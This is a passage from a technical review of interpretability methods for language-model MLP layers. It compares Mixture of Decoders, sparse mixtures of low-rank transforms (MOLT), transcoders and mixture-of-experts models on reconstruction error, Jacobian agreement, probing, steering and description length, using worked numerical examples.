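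The numbers of trained layers allow for only one run per configuration, so we can't tell how much the results vary between random seeds. The MxDs led in all four models, so chance is unlikely to explain the ranking, but the size of the gap is less certain. Repeating the runs would have taken a lot of computing time, since multiplying the listed training times by the number of layers gives about 100 days on a single graphics card for the whole set.

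The transcoders and MxDs were all trained on reconstruction error, with no final stage of training on KL divergence, so the comparison is even in this respect. It could still overstate the practical difference, because a transcoder that starts with more error has more to gain from that final stage. The tests also included no comparison with pruned neurons and a trained linear map.

### Replacing more than one layer

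Each test replaces only one MLP. Oldfield and colleagues do not report replacing all of a model's MLPs at once, so their results do not show how well an MxD works when replacements in earlier layers have changed its inputs.

In a speed test of single layers with 18.9 million parameters, processing 512 inputs at a time, an MxD took 1.457 milliseconds and a transcoder took 1.394, so the MxD was about 5% slower. Their memory use differed by less than 1%. An ordinary MLP with as many hidden units as this MxD would have only a ninth of the parameters. Running a model made entirely of MxDs could therefore take far more computing resources than running the original, even if it predicted text equally well.

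### Replications and later comparisons

The peer-reviewed paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and Oldfield and colleagues released their code. Peer reviewers do not normally repeat experiments, so publication does not independently confirm the results. Neither does the 2026 talk by Chrysos, who co-developed the method.

No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. The most relevant outside assessment comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who developed MOLTs. They say they are not yet confident about the advantages and disadvantages of MOLTs and Mixture of Decoders, and that comparing the two will take more work.

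A first check would need only a consumer graphics card. Training an MxD for one GPT-2 layer took about eight and a half hours on a GeForce RTX 3090. The control with only the dense part has an eighth of the parameters and should take no longer.

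## Mixtures of low-rank transforms

A sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT) also uses matrices as its sparse units, but it contains no dense MLP. If it imitates a layer better than a transcoder does, a hidden copy of the original MLP can't be the reason. Lindsey and colleagues published the method on 25 July 2025 in a post they describe as a preliminary update with many incomplete results.

### The gate and the map

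A MOLT receives the same input x as the MLP it replaces and computes

f(x) = Σ φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_tV_t x, summed over all transforms t

Each transform contributes to the output in three steps.

1. The gate compares x with the transform's own vector e_t, subtracts a threshold b_t and applies a nonlinear function φ. If φ is a ReLU, the gate is zero whenever e_t · x is below the threshold, and the transform is off.
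2. The matrix V_t reduces x to r numbers, and U_t expands them into a vector of full width. Together they form a linear map of rank r at most.
3. The layer multiplies this vector by the value of the gate and adds it to the output.

For example, let x = (2, 1, 1), and let the gate have e = (1, 0, 0) and b = 1, so that its value is 2 − 1 = 1. Let V have the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), and let U have the rows (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Then

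Vx = (3, 1)

UVx = (3, 2, 4)

and the transform adds (3, 2, 4) to the output. If x changes to (2, 2, 1), the gate is still 1 but the transform now adds (3, 4, 5), which points in a different direction. A transcoder feature could only have made (3, 2, 4) longer or shorter.

An attention head has a similar form, because it multiplies a low-rank linear map of a token's vector by a single number, the attention weight. Lindsey and colleagues want to treat transforms as the MLP's counterpart to attention heads, carrying features from one layer to the next.

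All of a MOLT's nonlinearity is in its gates, so with the gate values fixed, the layer is a linear map of x. An MxD expert, by contrast, acts on thousands of nonlinear hidden units.

A rank-one transform would compute φ(e · x − b)(v · x)u, where v and u are vectors. Apart from the threshold, this is one neuron of a gated MLP, with e and v as its input vectors and u as its output vector. A MOLT is therefore a gated MLP in which each group of neurons shares a gate.

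### The sparsity penalty

Lindsey and colleagues train a MOLT to reproduce the MLP's output and add a penalty on the gates. For each transform, they apply it to

‖U_tV_t‖_F × φ(e_t · x − b_t)

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the example, UV has the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 1), whose squared entries sum to 9. The norm is 3, and so is the product.

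The penalty uses the product of each gate value and the norm of its matrix. Without the norm, training could lower the penalty by halving every gate value and doubling every matrix, which leaves the output unchanged. Including the norm prevents this because the product stays the same. For example, a gate value of 1 and a norm of 3 become ½ and 6, and their product is still 3. Transcoder training often uses the length of a feature's decoder vector for the same purpose.

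Lindsey and colleagues mention L1 and tanh as possible penalties. An L1 penalty grows in proportion to the product, so it shrinks large activations as much as small ones. A tanh penalty levels off, so it has little effect on a transform that is already strongly active.

The Frobenius norm also favours large transforms. Suppose a transform of rank 512 has the same strength s in each of its 512 directions. Its norm is s√512, or about 22.6s. Splitting it into 512 rank-one transforms with the same gate would leave the output unchanged but raise the total norm to 512s. The L1 penalty is therefore about 23 times smaller for the single large transform. This seems reasonable if the 512 directions do one job together, but the penalty favours grouping them even if they don't.

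### How many transforms of each rank

Lindsey and colleagues got their best results on Claude 3.5 Haiku with a mixture of ranks. They make a MOLT larger by raising N while keeping the proportion of transforms at each rank fixed.

| Rank | Number of transforms | Combined rank |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | N | 512N |
| 256 | 2N | 512N |
| 128 | 4N | 512N |
| 64 | 8N | 512N |
| 32 | 16N | 512N |
| Total | 31N | 2,560N |

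Each rank receives about the same number of parameters, so more than half of the transforms have rank 32 and 3% have rank 512. The average rank is about 83. With the same total number of parameters, this mixture outperformed transforms that all had the same rank. The researchers say they have not fully explored the many other possible allocations.

The allocation also determines how many transforms replace a given number of transcoder features. A feature has 2d parameters in its encoder and decoder vectors, where d is the width of the stream. A transform of rank r has 2dr parameters in its two matrices and another d in its gate. The 31 transforms for N = 1 therefore have as many parameters as about 2,575 features.

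### Reconstruction error on Claude 3.5 Haiku

The main comparison uses the middle layer of Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders with matched parameter counts and increased the training steps in proportion to the number of features. Each doubling in size therefore took four times the compute, and five doublings took 1,024 times as much.

| | Smallest runs | Largest runs |
|---|---|---|
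| Relative compute | 1 | 1,024 |
| Relative number of parameters | 1 | 32 |
| Relative number of training steps | 1 | 32 |
| Transcoder features | about 310,000 | about 10 million |
| MOLT transforms with the same number of parameters | about 3,800 | about 120,000 |

The post gives the figure of 10 million features, and the other counts follow from the scaling rule and the rank allocation.

At a given L0, the MOLTs had significantly lower squared error than transcoders with the same number of parameters. Even the smallest MOLTs had a better trade-off between error and L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. By the counts above, MOLTs with fewer than 4,000 transforms did better than transcoders with 10 million features.

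Unlike the transcoders' error, the MOLTs' error was not levelling off at the largest sizes. Lindsey and colleagues think poor tuning may have caused the transcoders to level off. If so, better tuning would narrow the gap, and the factor of 1,024 would be too high. Better tuning probably wouldn't close such a wide gap completely, but the gap was measured on only one layer of one model.

These results concern reconstruction error, and the post gives no splice cost for either method. Lower error usually helps the model's predictions, but Shabalin and Piotrowski's pruned neurons had higher error than transcoders and still preserved the predictions better. Oldfield and colleagues measured both error and cross-entropy for MxD, so the evidence for MxD is stronger on this point.

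Lindsey and colleagues compare MOLTs with plain transcoders, but a skip transcoder would be a stronger baseline. A transform that is active on nearly every token works much like a low-rank skip connection, and it adds only one to L0. In the trained MOLTs, high-rank transforms tend to be active more often than low-rank ones, so some of the improvement over plain transcoders may come from transforms that act like skip connections. In Pythia-160M, adding a skip connection recovered about half of the performance lost by splicing in a plain transcoder.

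Another possible cause is that MOLTs multiply the gate by a linear function of x, as gated MLPs do but ordinary transcoders do not. On Llama 3.2 3B, matching the layer's gated form lowered an MxD's error almost tenfold. Anthropic has not published Haiku's architecture, so outsiders can't tell whether MOLTs had the same advantage on that model. A MOLT made only of rank-one transforms would be a good control, since it would keep the multiplication while each unit still wrote a single vector, as in a transcoder.

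### Agreement with the original Jacobian

Lindsey and colleagues also compared the replacements' Jacobians with the original layer's, using the cosine similarity that Shabalin and Piotrowski later adopted. They ran this test on the 18-layer research model from Anthropic's circuit-tracing work and had not yet repeated it on Haiku.

At the same L0, MOLTs scored substantially higher than transcoders. The transcoders' scores seemed to worsen as the dictionaries grew, while the MOLTs' scores were more stable.

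A MOLT's Jacobian is

J = Σ U_tV_t (φ_t I + φ′_t x e_tᵀ), summed over the active transforms

where φ_t is the value of the gate, φ′_t is its slope and I is the identity matrix. Every term starts with U_tV_t, so the rank of J can be as high as the sum of the active transforms' ranks. With ten active units, a transcoder's Jacobian has rank at most 10, while a MOLT's could reach about 830 if its active transforms had the average rank.

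A low-rank approximation is least accurate for a layer that responds equally strongly in every direction. If such a layer has width 4,096, the best matrix of rank k has a cosine similarity of √(k / 4,096) with the true Jacobian. This limit is 0.05 for the ten features and 0.45 for the ten transforms. Real layers respond more strongly in some directions than others, so both limits would be higher.

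Lookup features are a plausible cause of the larger transcoders' worse scores. A lookup feature recognises one narrow case and writes a stored answer, so it can produce the right output without reproducing how the output would change if the input changed. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results on Gemma 3 4B fit this explanation, since transcoder features that did not resemble neurons contributed almost nothing to the match with the MLP's Jacobian. The rank limit doesn't explain the worse scores, because it depends on the number of active features, not the size of the dictionary.

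However, a replacement doesn't need matrices to beat a transcoder on this test. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiments, pruned neurons also beat transcoders in late layers, with a single output vector per neuron. Changing the training could help transcoders too, for example by adding Olah's penalty on differences between the Jacobians. This penalty can't raise the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian, so comparing a MOLT with a transcoder trained this way would help separate the effect of the type of unit from the effect of the training objective.

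### What one active unit can do

All the MOLT comparisons hold L0 equal, so a rank-512 matrix and a single vector each count as one unit. The next table compares the two in a model of width 4,096, a size chosen only for illustration.

| | Transcoder feature | Transform of rank 32 | Transform of rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to L0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parameters | 8,192 | 266,240 | 4,198,400 |
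| Independent directions it can write in | 1 | 32 | 512 |
| Active features needed to do the same | 1 | 32 | 512 |

The last row assumes that the gate is on with a constant value. A ReLU feature can't be negative, so each direction needs a pair of features, one for positive values and one for negative ones:

(v · x)u = ReLU(v · x)u + ReLU(−v · x)(−u)

A transcoder needs a pair of features to copy each rank-one part of a transform, and only one feature of each pair is active at a time. Copying a transform of rank 512 therefore takes 1,024 features, of which 512 are active. The copy is still incomplete, because its features would keep firing when the transform's gate was off. The shared gate switches the whole transform off at once, which is useful and hard to reproduce with a transcoder.

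A MOLT with an L0 of 10 would use about as many weights per token as a transcoder with an L0 of 830, again assuming transforms of average rank. Since high-rank transforms are active more often, the equivalent transcoder L0 would be higher. A transcoder with 830 active features might have a very low error, but few people would call it sparse. Comparing the two at equal L0 is fair only if each transform is about as easy to understand as a feature, since a person would then have the same number of things to explain.

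A MOLT can leave nearly all of its weights unused on a given token. In the smallest Haiku MOLT, ten active transforms of average rank would hold about 0.3% of the weights, and ten of rank 512 would hold 1.6%. By contrast, the dense part of the GPT-2 MxD, which is used on every token, holds an eighth of the MxD's weights.

### Comparison with MxD

Storing a full matrix for every unit is impractical, so MxD shares one decoder among all its experts, and MOLT limits the rank of each map.

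| | MxD | MOLT |
|---|---|---|
| Input to each map | Dense hidden units | The layer's own input |
| Rank of each map | Usually full | 32 to 512 on Haiku |
| Parameters of the maps | Shared decoder, rescaled by each expert | Separate for each transform |
| Dense nonlinear part | Yes | No |
| Sparsity method in the main tests | TopK | Penalty on the gates |
| Models in the main tests | Four, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2 3B | Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model |

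A GPT-2 MxD has 21,490 experts. A MOLT with the same number of parameters and Haiku's mixture of ranks would have only about 300 transforms, though a researcher would probably choose lower ranks for such a small model. MxD thus has many more units that could specialise, but each has very few parameters of its own.

Separate parameters also let transforms differ in ways that MxD experts cannot. In the addition example, ten rotations cover all the sums of two final digits, and MxD experts that share a decoder can't implement them. In a MOLT, the gate can detect the second digit while U and V rotate the first, which needs only rank two per rotation. A MOLT could therefore represent addition compactly, but this doesn't show that the trained ones do.

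MOLT avoids the main objection to MxD's results, which is that an accurate dense part could produce a low error even if the experts do little. If every gate in MOLT were on with a constant value, the layer would be linear in x, and a linear map approximates most MLPs poorly. An accurate MOLT must therefore use its gates to change the computation from token to token. So MOLT's result is better evidence that sparse matrices can outperform sparse vectors, even though the MxD experiments cover more models and measures.

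Lindsey and colleagues learned of MxD when they published their post, and they added a comparison of the two designs. They suspect that low rank encourages transforms with narrower roles that are easier to interpret, but they haven't tested this against MxD.

### Does the μMoE experiment contradict MOLT?

Oldfield and colleagues conclude from their rank experiment that the most faithful approximations need full-rank experts. MOLT's success with low-rank maps seems to contradict this.

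The low-rank experts in that experiment come from μMoE (multilinear mixture of experts), an earlier design by Oldfield and others. These experts all build their outputs from one shared set of R vectors, where R is the rank. The spliced model predicted text well when R was close to the output width, but its loss rose noticeably at lower ranks.

Because the total number of parameters was fixed, lower-rank layers had more experts. On GPT-2, for example, a μMoE with as many parameters as the transcoder would have about 21,100 experts at rank 768 and about 36,100 at rank 192. The additional experts did not make up for the lower rank, because all the experts could write only in the same 192-dimensional subspace.

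MOLT has no such bottleneck, since each transform has its own U_t. Suppose a layer must produce (3, 0) on half of its tokens and (0, 3) on the other half. A rank-one μMoE has a single output direction, so it leaves at least half of the total squared length unexplained, however many experts it has. Two rank-one MOLT transforms can produce both outputs exactly, with only one active at a time. In the smallest Haiku MOLT, the ranks of all the transforms add up to about 310,000, far more than the width of any current language model's residual stream.

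The two results are therefore compatible. The μMoE experiment shows that forcing all outputs through a shared narrow space is harmful, while MOLT shows that narrow maps can work well if different tokens can use different ones. MOLT's result still counts against the broader claim that every unit needs full rank. The shared decoder gives an MxD high rank with almost no extra parameters, whereas doubling a transform's rank in a MOLT nearly doubles its parameters, so a fixed parameter budget allows fewer transforms.

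Nobody has yet run the equivalent test for MOLT in full, which would vary the rank from one upwards at a fixed number of parameters and measure how much performance the model loses when the MOLT is spliced in. Lindsey and colleagues found that mixed ranks work best, which suggests that the best rank varies from one computation to another.

### Later work

Between the MOLT post and early July 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team published no post that is identifiable from its title as a follow-up, though work could have continued without one. A September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues still describes MOLT as preliminary and under development. It also notes that the transforms have no feature directions of their own, so a researcher has to pair them with a separate method, such as an SAE, to describe what the model represents.

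Outsiders can't repeat the experiments exactly because the weights of Haiku and the 18-layer model aren't public. They could train a MOLT on one of the open models from the MxD experiments, which would allow the first direct comparison of the two designs, but no such study seems to have appeared by October 2026.

The survey covers a related method that also uses matrices as its units. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced adversarial parameter decomposition in 2026. It splits a model's weight matrices into rank-one components, only some of which matter on any given token. In a language model with about 67 million parameters, they varied the number of available components eightfold. The number that remained in use stayed between roughly 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew with the size of the dictionary.

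Bushnaq and colleagues take this stability as a sign of reduced feature splitting, one of the problems MOLT was meant to solve. They attribute it to their training method, which requires the model to keep working when any combination of supposedly unimportant components is removed. The trained decomposition met this requirement only partly, since a deliberate search could still find combinations whose removal changed the output drastically. The same count would be informative for MOLT, because if the number of transforms in use kept growing with the size of the MOLT, larger units alone would not have prevented splitting.

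## Whether the larger units can be understood

An accurate replacement layer helps with interpretability only if people can understand its parts. Researchers need to know when each unit is active and what it does to the output. A transcoder feature has a fixed output vector, so its effect is easy to state, but the effect of an MxD expert or a MOLT transform needs an explanation of its own.

### When a unit is active

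Oldfield and colleagues tested whether single units in layers with K = 32 detect known concepts. Their 24 text-level tasks classify whole passages by news topic, programming language, European language, the profession of the person described, or review sentiment. Ten token-level tasks use the tokens of people's surnames to classify them by occupation, gender, and whether they are alive.

For each task, the researchers recorded every unit's score and kept the 100 units whose average scores differed most between examples with and without the concept. They trained a separate classifier on each of these units and reported the best F1 score on held-out examples:

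F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged examples that have the concept, and R is the share of examples with the concept that the classifier flags. If a unit flags 80% of the articles about sport, and 60% of the articles it flags are about sport, its F1 is 0.69.

MxDs were competitive with transcoders on the text-level tasks, and they beat SAEs on news topics. They did slightly worse on average on the token-level tasks. Oldfield and colleagues consider these tasks harder, and also weaker evidence, because the training text may not have led any of the layers to learn the features they test for. They also looked for units that detect compound words and found none in their trained layers, although the Gemma 3 4B transcoder discussed earlier detected most common word pairs.

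The classifiers used each unit's score before TopK selection, so an expert could do well on a task even if it was rarely among the 32 active experts. The same is true of transcoder features, so the comparison is fair, but it is better evidence about the directions in the gate than about when experts are active.

For GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, Oldfield and colleagues also show tokens that activate the first nine experts by number, to avoid picking the best ones. The examples include both weak and strong activations. Some experts respond to punctuation, months, names, online games or abbreviations. Nine experts per model is a small sample, and the researchers describe the specialisation in Pythia-410M as moderate.

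For MOLTs, Lindsey and colleagues looked at text that activates each transform and found that the gates resemble ordinary features. In early layers they respond to particular tokens, and in middle and later layers to more abstract properties of the context. High-rank transforms, which are active more often, seemed about as easy to describe. One is active on full stops, and another on Spanish text. These are the developers' impressions, and they report no scores. Describing when a transform is active also leaves open what it does, because a large matrix that is active on Spanish text could compute many different things.

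### What single-unit probing can show

A good probing score is weak evidence that training has found a meaningful unit. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping the encoder or decoder vectors at or near random values. These SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on sparse probing (0.69 vs. 0.72), automated interpretability (0.87 vs. 0.90) and a test of targeted edits to the model (0.73 vs. 0.72).

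The same control would be easy to run on an MxD by fixing its gate at random values and training the rest. If the best experts still detected news topics about as well, the probing results would reflect information already in the layer's input and the large number of experts to choose from. Without this control, the results show only that MxDs and transcoders do equally well on a test that is fairly easy to pass.

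Low scores are ambiguous too. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features. Classifiers trained directly on these activations had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) reports a similar gap in a model that predicts protein structure. For strands, a structural element, the best single SAE feature had an F1 of 0.51, while a direct classifier had 0.82. But across the structural concepts in the same part of the model, a classifier using all the SAE features recovered about 97% of the direct classifier's F1.

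So MxD's slightly lower token-level scores might mean that several experts share the information about a person, not that the layer has lost it. *SAEBench* (2025), the source of the text-level tasks, similarly notes that one unit per concept is ideal for human readers, but that a model may spread a concept over several units.

A unit can also predict a label for the wrong reason. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained classifiers on SAE features for 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage over ordinary classifiers. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the eight features that best separated the training examples included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. When they kept only the most relevant feature, the classifier worked better on altered test data.

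### Steering with experts

Steering tests a unit's effect by adding its contribution to the model's computation and seeing what the model writes. For a transcoder feature with decoder vector dₙ, and for an MxD expert with matrix Wₙ, Oldfield and colleagues changed the layer's output y to

transcoder: y + λdₙ

MxD: y + λWₙᵀz

with the strength λ set to 100. They steered with the first 100 units of each layer, one at a time. For each unit, the model wrote ten continuations of "Let's talk about", each 32 tokens long. Two other language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, then rated each set of ten on a scale from 0 to 1. One rating measured how far the texts shared a concept, theme, style or structure, and the other measured grammatical fluency.

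MxDs scored about as well as the other methods, with a similar trade-off between the two ratings. This is evidence that experts affect what the model writes and don't merely correlate with properties of its input. But the judges didn't know what normally activates each unit. If an expert responds to month names but steering with it produces ten texts about food, the expert would still get a high rating for a shared theme. A better test would check whether the theme of the steered text matches a description of the expert's gate.

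Testing on a single prompt is a particular problem for MxD, because an expert's effect depends on the hidden units z. In the earlier two-unit example, the expert with scale factors (2, −1) adds (8, −3) when z = (1, 1) and (2, −2) when z = (1, 0). In a real layer, the base output can also change sign, which reverses the expert's effect. An expert that produces a consistent theme after "Let's talk about" might therefore do something else after a different prompt, so the test should cover many prompts.

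### MOLT transforms in attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues found it harder to interpret what transforms do than when they are active. They began by training SAEs on the residual stream just before and just after the MOLT layer. For a feature before the layer with decoder vector d_i, and a feature after it with encoder vector e_j, a transform connects the two with strength

e_j · (UVd_i)

The strongest connections were hard to interpret, presumably because interference can make two features appear strongly connected even if they never affect each other on real text.

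Attribution graphs worked better. An attribution graph, as developed by Ameisen and colleagues, describes the model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes include the active features, and its edges show how much one feature contributes to another. A transform has no fixed output vector, so Lindsey and colleagues label each edge with the transforms that carry it, rather than treating transforms as ordinary feature nodes.

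If we hold the gate at its value φ_t, the contribution of feature i to feature j through transform t is

φ_t × z_i × (e_j · U_tV_t d_i)

where z_i is the activation of feature i. Take the transform from the earlier MOLT example, whose matrix UV has the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 1), with a gate value of 1. A feature with decoder vector (0, 1, 0) and activation 2 passes through the transform as 2 × (0, 2, 1) = (0, 4, 2). If a later feature has the encoder vector (0, 1, 0), it receives a contribution of 4. A feature with decoder vector (1, 0, 0) passes through as a multiple of (1, 0, 1) and contributes nothing to the same later feature.

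The factor in brackets depends only on the weights, as it does for a pair of transcoder features. MOLTs therefore keep part of the transcoder's advantage for tracing circuits, although a researcher also has to know when the gate is on. An MxD has no such fixed factor, because a nonlinear encoder separates the input features from the experts.

Using these graphs, Lindsey and colleagues found some transforms that perform interpretable computations, but other cases were less clear. Many edges pass through transforms that are active on key words such as "is" or "Assistant". These words appear in so many contexts that we can learn little about what a transform does there just from knowing that it is active.

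In another case, a "France" transform carries a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. The transform seems redundant, since an edge from "France" to "Paris" would be just as informative without it. A transform for "capital of" that carried France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo would explain much more. The "France" feature may also help switch on the "France" transform, but the formula above omits this effect because it holds the gate fixed.

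Lindsey and colleagues don't report what share of the transforms are clear. They also find these graphs somewhat harder to work with than those built from transcoders. The evidence so far shows that some transforms make sense, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that most do.

### The dense hidden units of an MxD

A good description of every expert in an MxD, along with which ones are active on a token and how strongly, isn't enough to determine the layer's output, because the experts only rescale the output of a dense MLP. In the two-unit example, the same experts are active with the same coefficients when z = (1, 1) and when z = (1, 0), so the combined scale is (2, 0.5) in both cases. But the output is (8, 1.5) in the first case and (2, 1) in the second. A transcoder always produces the same output when the same features are active with the same activations.

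The main objection to MxD as a method of interpretation is that its larger units may be hard to understand. The hidden units have the same form as the original neurons and are probably just as polysemantic. If a shared expert provides most of the combined scale, the list of specialised experts may give almost no information about the output.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, state a more general requirement they call independent additivity. A person should be able to understand each feature separately and then combine these explanations to understand the whole. Features that each add their own vector meet this requirement, but in their view dense activations don't, because understanding one means keeping track of all the others. MxD experts add up for a fixed z, but each one's contribution depends on every hidden unit.

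People might be able to interpret the hidden units too. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite evidence that a polysemantic neuron's strongest activations fall into coherent clusters, and they hypothesise that a small set of neurons firing together identifies each cluster. But they note that activity spread across many neurons is much harder to interpret. MxD seems to depend on such activity, since its error rose when ReLU removed many of the small activations. Keeping only the hidden units with the largest activations would make the layer easier to interpret, but probably less accurate.

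Oldfield and colleagues would reply that a faithful replacement is valuable in itself. A poor approximation may omit important parts of the computation. An accurate one can replace the MLP in the running model, so its experts can be used for monitoring and steering without running a separate network alongside. This defence is reasonable if the goal is monitoring or steering, but less convincing if the goal is to explain the layer's output. The original MLP already produces that output exactly, and the MxD adds labels and controls to the computation but leaves much of it unexplained.

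The case for MOLT is stronger because it has no dense hidden units. Lindsey and colleagues mean for researchers to interpret its transforms together with SAE features. If an SAE describes the layer's input as a sum of features, then with the gate values fixed, MOLT's output is a sum with one term for each pair of an active feature and an active transform. Researchers can examine each term, which is a vector, separately. Ten active transforms and 65 active features would give 650 terms, though many would presumably be negligible.

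The drawback is that this reintroduces the SAE's error. Whatever the SAE misses in the input still passes through the transforms, but the explanation doesn't cover it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest, but have not yet explored, rewriting this error as a sum of feature–transform pairs from the previous layer. A concept too rare to have its own SAE feature might then appear as a common feature combined with a common transform.

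### Counting more than active units

K counts a feature, an expert and a rank-512 transform as one unit each, so a fairer measure would include how many numbers each active unit needs on a token. A transcoder feature needs only its activation. A transform of rank r needs its gate value and the r numbers that pass through it, so ten transforms of rank 83 need 840 numbers. An MxD expert needs one coefficient, but the active experts also share a base output with 768 entries in GPT-2.

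Description length makes this more precise by measuring how many bits it takes to convey the activations. For K active units chosen from N, Ayonrinde and colleagues use the approximate upper bound

K × (B + log₂ N)

where B is the number of bits for each activation and log₂ N is the number needed to identify the unit. For a GPT-2 SAE with 65 active features out of 25,000 and B = 7, this gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at 7 bits each would take 5,376.

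The next table applies the same formula to Oldfield and colleagues' GPT-2 layers at K = 32, again with 7 bits per number.

| What the description includes | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Transcoder: 32 of 24,576 features | 691 |
| MxD: 32 of 21,490 experts, nothing else | 685 |
| MxD: the experts and the base output | 6,061 |
| MxD: the experts and all 3,072 hidden units | 22,189 |
| The layer's output, with no decomposition | 5,376 |

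The transcoder and the MxD look equally simple if we count only active units. Once we include the base output, the MxD's description is about nine times as long as the transcoder's, and longer than a plain list of the output's entries.

This comparison is biased against the MxD, because its approximation is more accurate and its base output doesn't need 7 bits per entry. Suppose the transcoder leaves 20% of the output unexplained, the MxD leaves 2%, and we want to convey the output with an error of 4%. An ideal code needs at most (768 / 2) × log₂(f / g) bits to reduce the error from f to g. Reducing the transcoder's error from 20% to 4% takes up to 892 bits, for a total of about 1,580. The MxD already has an error of 2%, so its base output can add only about 2% more. Conveying the base output that accurately takes up to 2,167 bits, for a total of about 2,850. Sending the layer's output directly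 takes up to 1,783 bits.

The MxD's description is now less than twice as long as the transcoder's, but still longer than the description with no decomposition. These lengths are upper limits, so the true values could be closer together. The MxD would do better if its base output were much simpler than the layer's output, but that seems unlikely because the dense part serves as a near-copy of the original MLP.

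For a MOLT, the description takes about 1,560 bits, with 1,405 for an SAE description of the input and another 152 for the gates when ten of about 300 transforms are active. The SAE in this example explains only 93% of the variance, so the total isn't directly comparable with the others. The total also leaves out the effort of understanding the matrices. The bits needed to describe their weights become negligible when spread over enough tokens, but a person still has to learn what each transform does.

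Even among ordinary features, a lower K doesn't always mean a simpler description. Suppose two independent features, A and B, are each present on 10% of tokens. An SAE with one unit for each averages 0.20 active units per token. Adding a third unit that replaces the other two on tokens with both features lowers this average to 0.19. But the description length, calculated from how often each unit fires, rises from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this kind of example to show that minimising K encourages unnecessary feature splitting. On images of handwritten digits, their sparsest SAEs learned features that resembled whole digits from the dataset, while the SAE with the shortest description learned reusable pen strokes.

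Description length can also favour units larger than a single vector. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, trained SAEs whose units are blocks of several directions on DINOv3, a vision model. They measured description length as the total bits needed to identify the active blocks, encode the values inside them, correct the remaining error and transmit the dictionary. Blocks take fewer bits to identify than single features. Choosing 32 single features out of 32,000 takes about 361 bits, while choosing 8 blocks of four out of 8,000 takes about 88. Larger blocks also reduce the remaining error, but they contain more values to encode.

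At an error of 20%, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and the best block size was two to four dimensions. When Fel and colleagues allowed blocks of up to 16 dimensions, the average block used only about three. In InceptionV1, an older vision model, one block represented curves of every orientation, whereas an SAE had used a separate feature for each narrow range of angles.

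These results support the idea that some concepts need more than one vector, but not necessarily the 32 to 512 dimensions of a MOLT transform or the full rank of an MxD expert. The best sizes could differ, because the blocks represent concepts in a vision model, whereas transforms and experts carry out computations in a language model. Fel and colleagues interpret each block by its overall strength, which shows where the concept is present, and by the main directions in which its contribution varies. Researchers could interpret a transform or expert the same way, using the vectors it adds on different tokens. If three directions accounted for most of the variation in those vectors, the unit would be much easier to understand than its rank suggests.

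## Models trained with sparse experts from the start

Researchers fit SAEs, transcoders, MxDs and MOLTs to a model that has already been trained, and these approximations can introduce errors. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model already has sparse units, because each MoE layer contains small networks called experts and runs only a few of them on each token. Researchers can study these experts without replacing any part of the model, so its loss doesn't increase (L_splice = L_orig).

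Any performance loss from sparsity would arise during pretraining, since the model may predict text worse than a dense model trained with the same compute. Having no performance loss from splicing also doesn't show that people can understand the experts, because a dense model's own neurons have no such loss either.

### What sparse experts cost in pretraining

In an MoE layer, a small network called the router does the same job as an MxD's gate. It selects a few experts for each token, and the layer multiplies each selected expert's output by a routing weight and adds the results. Each expert is usually a gated MLP, so it is nonlinear, unlike a MOLT transform. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, has 64 experts of 1,024 neurons in each layer and selects eight, so each token uses 8,192 of the layer's 65,536 neurons.

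Compute per token depends mainly on the active parameters, while memory depends on all of them. A sparse-expert model can therefore perform better or worse than a dense one, depending on whether the experimenter matches the two models on compute per token or on memory.

At roughly equal compute, models with sparse experts usually predict text better than dense models. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, trained small 19-layer models on 10 billion tokens of science text and source code. The average cross-entropy was 2.452 nats for the dense models and 2.220 for the standard MoEs, so the MoEs' perplexity was 21% lower. The MoEs used 3.5% more compute per token and had 3.5 times as many parameters. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, also found that MoEs used compute more efficiently than dense models, at training budgets from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸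 operations.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) found that a dense toy model had a lower loss than MoEs with the same total number of parameters. The networks had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. The MoEs divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts and used only four or five dimensions on any input. The difference in loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 across all levels of feature sparsity, and it narrowed as the number of experts grew.

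The dense network used superposition to represent more features than it had dimensions, while the MoEs stored only about one feature per dimension. Two features that the router sends to different experts can't interfere with each other, and an expert that receives only some of the features gains less from packing them tightly.

Chaudhari and colleagues also report that superposition falls as the number of experts rises, but this trend is less certain. Their measure takes a routing-weighted average over experts and divides it by the number of active experts, which was one, two and five in the three MoEs. If the routing weights sum to one, as the paper's definition implies, the division alone lowers the scores of the models with more experts. The division doesn't affect the score of the four-expert model, which had one expert active at a time and still showed less superposition than the dense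 network.

### Neurons inside the experts

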